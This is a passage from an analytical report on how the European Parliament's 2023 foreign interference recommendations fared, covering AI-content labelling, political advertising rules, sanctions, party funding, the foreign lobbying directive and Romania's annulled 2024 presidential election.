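In paragraph 77, members urged lawmakers to adopt the regulation on political advertising in good time for the 2024 elections. Lawmakers adopted it in March 2024, but most of it did not apply until 10 October 2025. Only a few provisions were in force for the European elections. One of them banned refusing advertisements merely because the sponsor is based in another EU country, which helped parties to campaign across borders. Parliament had also wanted to stop buyers from outside the EU, but the EU-wide ban covers only the last three months before a vote.

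The party would also struggle to place its advertisement. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU before the new rules applied, and Meta followed in July 2025. Both companies called the requirements unworkable or legally uncertain. TikTok had never allowed such advertisements. The most detailed transparency rules therefore apply to a product that the biggest platforms no longer sell, while anyone can still publish unpaid posts, which have fewer safeguards. This probably favours parties that already have many followers or whose posts provoke strong reactions. If so, campaigns now depend more on the ranking algorithms that members complained about in recital Z.

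### Do labels appear, and do they work?

Before the duty took effect, platforms often failed to label AI content even when they had promised to. In 2025, the publication *Indicator* posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on several large platforms and found that only about 30% were labelled. *The Washington Post* uploaded a single AI-generated video, with its metadata intact, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it was not real, and only in the description, where few people look. These results provide little evidence about compliance since August 2026, but they show that a mark added by an AI tool can easily be lost before the content reaches viewers.

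Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain headlines with and without an AI label. The label made people less willing to believe and share a headline, whether it was true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. An AI label is therefore an imprecise way to counter falsehoods, and it disadvantages people who use AI honestly.

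Persuasion seems harder to undo. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) had about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments on public policy. Most of those who saw an AI label believed it, but the arguments changed their opinions as much as they changed the opinions of people who saw no label. In a test closer to the pension video, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people deepfakes of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, even when they had received a specific warning that the video was fake and believed the warning.

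When Meta signed the labelling code, it warned that a growing array of labels would end up "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026). The argument is self-interested, since Meta would bear some of the cost of more labels, but it is not absurd. If labels are everywhere, people may stop noticing them. If they are common but incomplete, people may take a missing label as a sign that something is genuine, which would help those who ignore the rules.

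Covert foreign campaigns will ignore labelling duties. An operator abroad who posts a deepfake on the open internet for viewers in the EU has to label it, but no authority can easily fine an anonymous network of accounts. Marking by the maker of the AI tool is more promising, since it does not depend on the honesty of the person who posts. It fails when a campaign runs an openly available model on its own computers and switches the marking off. Labels are therefore a modest defence against the foreign interference that worried Parliament. They are more useful against domestic parties, which authorities can trace and which have reputations to protect.

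### Do these rules police opinion?

Several members on the right rejected the whole approach in the debate of 1 June, as recorded by the European Parliament. Thierry Mariani, of France's National Rally, said that a "Ministry of Truth" was not far off. He objected to paragraph 33, on experts who appear on news channels, to paragraph 35, on a European media board, and to the attention paid to Twitter. Rob Rooken, a Dutch conservative, thought EU DisinfoLab was already such a ministry and that the real aim was to limit free speech. Anders Vistisen, of the Danish People's Party, argued that the majority cared mainly about disinformation that went against it. He said Denmark had faced far more Russian disinformation during the Cold War and had responded with free speech instead of banning the communists.

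Jourová replied that she "sharply" disagreed and that all the Commission's initiatives aimed to strengthen the protection of free speech. This was more an assurance than an argument, but the report's text counters some of the complaints. In paragraph 33, the European Parliament only asked channels to be more open about who their experts are, and in paragraph 35 it insisted that the media board be independent of the Commission and governments. EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit organisation in Brussels, has no power to prohibit speech.

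The objection is weakest against AI labels. A label gives the origin of a video without judging whether its message is true, and the party in the example can still accuse its rival of planning pension cuts. The objection has more force against the demands in paragraphs 53 and 59. If people can sue a platform for leaving a false post online, its safest course is to delete anything doubtful, including posts that turn out to be true. Members saw some of this danger, since in paragraph 57 they also wanted better ways to appeal against excessive moderation. But they did not explain who would decide what counts as misinformation when a case is disputed during a campaign.

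The DSA avoids part of the problem by regulating platforms' systems rather than legal posts. But it still treats disinformation as a risk that platforms must reduce, and a company that fears a fine may reduce it by hiding lawful opinions. The dispute has since spread beyond Parliament. In December 2025 the US government barred Thierry Breton, who had overseen the DSA as a commissioner until 2024, from entering the country. It accused him of pressing American platforms to censor Americans.

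## Protecting elections: coordination, money, infrastructure and sanctions

Foreign states can attack elections in ways that platform rules don't cover. In recitals AW to BA, the European Parliament listed several, including fraudulent ballots, blocked polling stations and false information about the date of the vote. Members also worried about foreign money, because journalists kept uncovering Russian payments to politicians in the EU (recital BD). Another concern was cyberattacks, one of which had shut down Parliament's website in November 2022 after members voted to declare Russia a state sponsor of terrorism.

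Recital BA describes the aim of destroying trust in democracy. An attacker who mainly wants this can succeed even after being caught, because news of the attack also makes people doubt the result.

According to the European Parliament's record of the debate on 1 June 2023, the Spanish social democrat Nacho Sánchez Amor said that European elections are a single election held under 27 electoral systems, so an attacker only has to find the weakest one. This division also limits the damage, because nobody can alter the whole count from one place.

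### A strategy, a centre and a committee

The coordinated strategy in paragraph 3 was mainly a task for the Commission and national governments. The proposed Centre for Information Integrity (paragraph 10) would support it by analysing data, helping authorities trace campaigns to their source and bringing together national and EU officials.

In paragraph 14, Parliament suggested a Rapid Alert System for members of the European and national parliaments, partly to stop politicians from passing on disinformation themselves. The EU's diplomatic service has run a system of that name since 2019, but it connects governments and EU institutions. In paragraph 16, Parliament also asked for a permanent body of its own to monitor interference.

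The Commission first responded on 12 December 2023 with the Defence of Democracy package, which consisted of a policy paper, a proposed directive on lobbying for foreign governments and two non-binding recommendations, one on elections and one on citizens' participation. The package created neither the centre nor the new alert system. Markéta Gregorová had anticipated this in June, when she asked why the Commission had no majority for "more than recommendations again".

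The European Democracy Shield, which the Commission presented in November 2025, came closer to what Parliament wanted. The strategy brings together work on elections, media and foreign interference, and includes a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, where national authorities and EU institutions can share warnings and expertise. But member states choose whether to take part, and the Commission did not propose a law giving the centre its own powers.

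Parliament did not give itself a permanent body either. Kalniete had told the chamber that the next Parliament would need a dedicated committee, and in December 2024 members set up another temporary one, on the Democracy Shield. On 23 June 2026 this committee called for a centre with a legal mandate and its own budget, according to the European Parliament's *Special committee adopts proposals to improve the European Democracy Shield* (2026). Ancsy (2026) reports in *Az EP különbizottsága elfogadta az Európai Demokráciapajzs megerősítését célzó javaslatokat* that all member states would have to belong to the centre.

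The full Parliament approved the committee's final report on 15 September 2026 by 420 votes to 220, with 26 abstentions (ForUA, *Європарламент пропонує створити єдиний центр протидії іноземному втручанню*, 2026). Members were again most concerned about sensitive moments such as elections (RTP, *Escudo Europeu da Democracia*, 2026). More than three years after paragraph 3 of the June 2023 report, they still wanted a single European response (Gaveas, *Ευρωκοινοβούλιο*, 2026).

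Support had weakened, however. Of the votes cast for or against, 87% were in favour in June 2023 and 66% in September 2026. The two texts differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but far-right parties had gained seats in the 2024 elections, and many of them had opposed this policy from the start.

### Party money

European political parties are alliances of national parties, such as the European People's Party. EU law already barred them from taking donations from outside the EU, and a small EU body, the Authority for European Political Parties and European Political Foundations, checks their accounts. But a foreign donor can get around the ban by giving through a middleman inside the EU.

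In paragraph 69, the European Parliament wanted the authority to be able to ask donors' banks directly where money came from. It also wanted national financial intelligence units, which receive banks' reports of suspicious payments, to alert the authority automatically. In 2025, lawmakers agreed on a revised regulation on European parties that tightened the checks on the parties' donors.

Most campaign money, though, passes through national parties, which are subject to national law. In paragraph 74, members called for a general ban on funding from outside the EU and asked national governments to close loopholes in their own laws. The EU has not introduced such a ban. In paragraph 75, members made an exception for parties from like-minded countries outside the EU, which they said should still be able to join European parties and pay contributions.

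A ban on donations can also miss other kinds of support, such as loans. Glucksmann told the chamber that Marine Le Pen's party still owed millions to a regime whose strategic vision she had adopted. He was referring to a 2014 loan from a Russian-linked bank, which the National Rally finished repaying in September 2023. By then, France had barred parties from borrowing from banks outside the European Economic Area.

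The Voice of Europe affair exposed a bigger gap. In March 2024, the Czech government sanctioned this Prague-based news site and Viktor Medvedchuk, a pro-Russian Ukrainian politician whom it accused of running the site. National intelligence services had found the network, which Czech officials said had paid politicians from several EU countries, reportedly in cash or cryptocurrency. Automatic bank alerts would have been unlikely to catch such payments.

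### Voting systems

Members had again asked for election systems to count as critical infrastructure. The directive on critical entities would then require the operators of voter registers, voting machines and the computers that collect results to assess their risks, guard against them and report serious incidents quickly. The 2023 package left the directive's list of sectors unchanged. Instead, the Commission encouraged better protection in its recommendation on elections, which left the decision to national governments.

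Paragraph 72 also states that paper ballots should have "a verifiable paper trail" and undergo independent audits. A paper ballot is itself a paper trail, so members presumably meant that officials should always be able to check an electronic result against paper. Most EU countries already vote on paper. The requirement is harder to apply in Estonia, where more than half of voters cast their ballots online in the March 2023 parliamentary election. Online voting relies on cryptographic checks, which outside experts can examine but ordinary voters cannot follow as they can a count of paper ballots.

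In November 2023, Parliament, the Commission, national authorities and the EU's cybersecurity agency rehearsed their response to cyberattacks on the European elections. Parliament hosted the exercise, having complained about its exclusion from the 2022 one.

### Sanctions and the question of which countries to name

Kalniete wanted those who try to influence European democracies to face "unbearably high prices", as Seynaeve reported in January 2023. In paragraph 114, members asked for a sanctions regime specifically for FIMI and a better ability to establish who was behind a campaign. They also wanted governments to discuss dropping the unanimity requirement for sanctions on high-risk states, so that a single government could no longer block them.

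Paragraph 6 deals with the choice of targets. Members wanted to replace the country-agnostic approach with a list of high-risk states, modelled on the EU's rules against money laundering. The European Parliament suggested six possible criteria:

- engaging in foreign interference
- running a programme to steal the EU's intellectual property
- legally forcing private companies or citizens to help intelligence services
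- consistently violating human rights
- seeking to overturn the existing international legal order
- enforcing an authoritarian ideology beyond the state's own borders.

Supporters saw this as a way to save effort, because the threat often comes from a specific group of persistent states. Bart Groothuis, who negotiated the text for the liberals, made this argument in Renew Europe's *Foreign interference and disinformation* (2023).

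A list's weakness is that it draws attention away from countries that are not on it. The report's own recital X describes a large operation serving Indian interests, with hundreds of fake media outlets, and the corruption affair in Parliament concerned Qatar and Morocco. A list confined to Russia and China would have missed all three countries. A list that applied the human rights criterion strictly would include many of the EU's trading partners, and governments would face pressure to leave some out.

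The EU has not adopted a general list. On 8 October 2024, the Council created a sanctions regime for Russia's destabilising activities abroad, which covers sabotage, cyberattacks, election interference and information manipulation. The regime covers more kinds of conduct than Parliament's proposal, but only when linked to Russia. The Council can freeze the assets of the people it lists, forbid anyone in the EU to give them money and ban them from entering the EU, but it still needs unanimity to do so.

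By the end of 2025, the Council had listed nearly 60 people and 17 organisations under this regime. One of them was John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow whom researchers had linked to DCWeekly, the website that used OpenAI's models to rewrite articles. According to Ancsy, the Democracy Shield committee asked in June 2026 for more listings, including of non-EU companies, especially Chinese ones, that help Russia evade sanctions.

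These sanctions probably do not impose "unbearably high prices" on most of their targets. A Russian intelligence officer with no bank account in the EU loses little. The sanctions do much more harm to people who live or do business in the EU, including some of the most disputed targets.

### The register of foreign lobbyists

The directive proposed in the 2023 package concerned legal but hidden influence. Consultancies, think tanks, charities and anyone else lobbying in the EU for a non-EU government would have to join a national register and disclose the client and the annual payment. Authorities could fine those who failed to register, up to 1% of turnover for companies.

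The European Commission justified the proposal partly as a single-market measure, because lobbying firms faced different rules in each country. It also acknowledged that comparable data on such campaigns were scarce and that it could not easily estimate how much foreign governments spent on them. The directive would produce the missing data, but only about clients willing to register.

More than 200 civil society organisations had protested in the spring of 2023, before the Commission published anything. They feared a European version of the "foreign agent" laws that Russia has used to stigmatise and close down independent groups. They argued that such a register would cast suspicion on anyone with a foreign grant and give governments such as Hungary's an excuse for harsher laws of their own. Many preferred a register of all lobbying, whether for foreign or domestic clients.

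Jourová told members that the directive would neither ban nor criminalise anything and would differ from the Russian and Georgian laws in "aim, scope, supervision and sanctions", according to the European Parliament's record. The directive does differ from the Georgian bill of 2023, since it concerns work done for a foreign government, whereas the bill covered organisations that received a fifth of their income from abroad, whatever they did with it. The Commission postponed the package to carry out a full impact assessment, partly because of members' concerns.

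But in paragraph 98 of its report, Parliament had itself asked for something closer to what the organisations feared, supporting "enhanced registration and disclosure requirements" for civil society groups, think tanks and companies that receive foreign funding, without limiting these requirements to lobbying for governments. Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield, a French Green, warned in the debate that talk of foreign interference sometimes came "dangerously close" to calling for NGOs to be criminalised.

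Because of the delay, the directive could not apply to the 2024 elections, and lawmakers had still not adopted it two years after it was proposed. The directive might not have stopped Voice of Europe, whose backers had strong reasons not to register, but it could have made such a network easier to punish, because a failure to register is easier to prove than a conspiracy to influence politics.

### The European elections of June 2024

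The Commission's June 2025 report on the 2024 European elections described attempts at manipulation and cyberattacks, but none that disrupted the vote. On the first day of voting, for example, pro-Russian hackers flooded the websites of Dutch political parties with traffic. The sites had problems, but people could still vote.

The EU's diplomatic service came to a similar view in its March 2025 threat report. It counted 505 incidents of foreign information manipulation worldwide between November 2023 and November 2024, and elections were among the main occasions for them. In the EU, the Russian campaign Doppelgänger was still publishing articles on copies of well-known news sites nearly two years after researchers first exposed it.

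These reviews are reassuring about the running of the election, but they provide little evidence about the defences. Both institutions were judging a system they had helped to build, and an election without a major incident could mean that the protection worked or that nobody attempted a serious attack. As for recital BA, turnout was about 51%, almost the same as in 2019. This does not suggest a sudden collapse of trust, but turnout is a poor measure of trust. Five months later, a national election tested the EU's defences much more severely.

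### Romania annuls an election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. He declared no campaign spending, although his videos had reached a huge audience on TikTok. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and then confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, President Klaus Iohannis released summaries of intelligence reports. On 6 December, when Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the second round, the court annulled the whole election.

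According to the intelligence summaries, about 25,000 TikTok accounts became very active two weeks before the vote, and one user spent $381,000 to promote Georgescu. The services also reported more than 85,000 attempted attacks on election computer systems. They saw signs of a state actor and described similar Russian operations elsewhere, but published no proof that Russia had organised or paid for the campaign. The court relied mainly on the undeclared money and the opaque use of digital technology, which it believed had misled voters and given one candidate an unfair advantage.

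The Romanian news site Snoop then reported that tax investigators had traced one set of influencer videos to the National Liberal Party, a governing party with its own candidate. The videos described an ideal president without naming anyone, and many commenters supplied Georgescu's name. The party said someone had hijacked its campaign. In September 2025, prosecutors charged Georgescu over an alleged plot to cause violent unrest after the annulment, and also described a Russian online operation. He denies wrongdoing.

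In January 2025 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's body of constitutional experts, issued general advice that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances and should not rely on classified intelligence alone, because voters must be able to see the reasons. By that standard the Romanian decision looks weak, even if the suspicions behind it were justified. The authorities barred Georgescu from the repeat election in May 2025, which the centrist Nicușor Dan won.

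Parliament's proposals would have helped only partly. The paper ballots were useful because the recount let officials rule out a falsified count and concentrate on the campaign. Recognising election systems as critical infrastructure might have made their computers more secure, but nobody showed that the cyberattacks had changed any votes.

The donation tracing in paragraph 69 would not have applied to Georgescu, who ran as an independent in a national election. Romanian law already required him to declare his funding, but enforcement failed. A list of high-risk countries would not have identified videos paid for by a Romanian party. Sanctions would have come too late, because investigators needed far longer than the two weeks between the rounds to establish who was responsible.

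A centre that pooled evidence might have made the most difference, if it had noticed the coordinated accounts before the first round and TikTok had acted on the warning. The Commission opened a DSA case against TikTok on 17 December 2024. It is examining whether TikTok did enough to stop fake accounts from exploiting its recommendation system. It is also examining how TikTok handled political advertising, including payments to influencers, which can get around the platform's ban on such advertising. The Commission had not reached a decision by early 2026.

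The annulment may also have served the aim described in recital BA. Many Romanians concluded that foreigners had manipulated their election, and many others concluded that judges had stolen it. Both beliefs damage trust, regardless of what Russia did.

### Who decides what counts as interference?

Clare Daly had accused the report's supporters of a kind of European neo-McCarthyism, according to The European Conservative's *MEPs clash over Russian disinformation report*. She set out her legal objections in The Left's minority position, which accepts that attempts at interference are real but rejects the "invention" of a new offence of foreign interference and sanctions against people accused of disinformation inside the EU (European Parliament, 2023, French version of the committee report). Daly predicted that such measures would lead to abuse and discourage people from exercising their democratic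 rights.

Her colleague Mick Wallace asked in the debate who would judge whether someone was guilty of this "vaguely defined crime". He expected it to be the Council, which he described as a political body that works in secret.

The complaint about definitions is partly justified. The diplomatic service's definition calls FIMI a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of behaviour, and in recital CB members regretted that people could engage in foreign interference without fear of penalty unless they broke another law. A court would need terms more precise than "manipulative" and "coordinated" before it could punish anyone, though these may be good enough for analysts describing a campaign.

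Later listings have also made Wallace's question less hypothetical. In 2025, the Council imposed sanctions on Hüseyin Doğru, a journalist living in Berlin, and Jacques Baud, a retired Swiss colonel living in Brussels, whom it accused of supporting Russian information manipulation. Both reject the accusation, and no court had convicted either of an offence. They can challenge their listing before the EU's General Court, which sometimes annuls sanctions. Their money stays frozen while they wait, and they need official permission to use it for living expenses.

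To prevent abuse, the European Parliament asked in paragraph 5 for strong safeguards for freedom of expression and opinion in every measure, and in paragraph 129 it insisted on respect for civil society, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the judgments of the European courts. It also said that nobody should use the fight against interference to justify restrictive policies, including inside the EU. These are sound principles, but neither paragraph specifies what evidence the Council needs to impose a sanction or requires a judge to approve one before it takes effect.

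Poland had given an example of the danger days before the vote. A few months before a parliamentary election, its government had created a commission on Russian influence that could bar people from certain public offices for up to ten years. Beata Szydło and Ryszard Czarnecki, of Poland's governing party, told the chamber that the commission was doing the same work as Parliament's special committee. But Parliament's committee could only hold hearings and write reports, while the Polish commission could end an opposition leader's career. The European Commission began legal action against Poland a week later.

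Similar objections returned in 2026, this time from the right. In *Democracy Shield wird zum Zensurschild* (2026), Austria's Freedom Party (FPÖ) called the Democracy Shield a "censorship shield" and complained of an ever denser system for monitoring and influencing political debate. This exaggerates the role of the resilience centre, which shares warnings but cannot delete a post or fine its author. The Council's sanctions are a more serious concern because they can deprive a person of almost all income for statements that may be legal.
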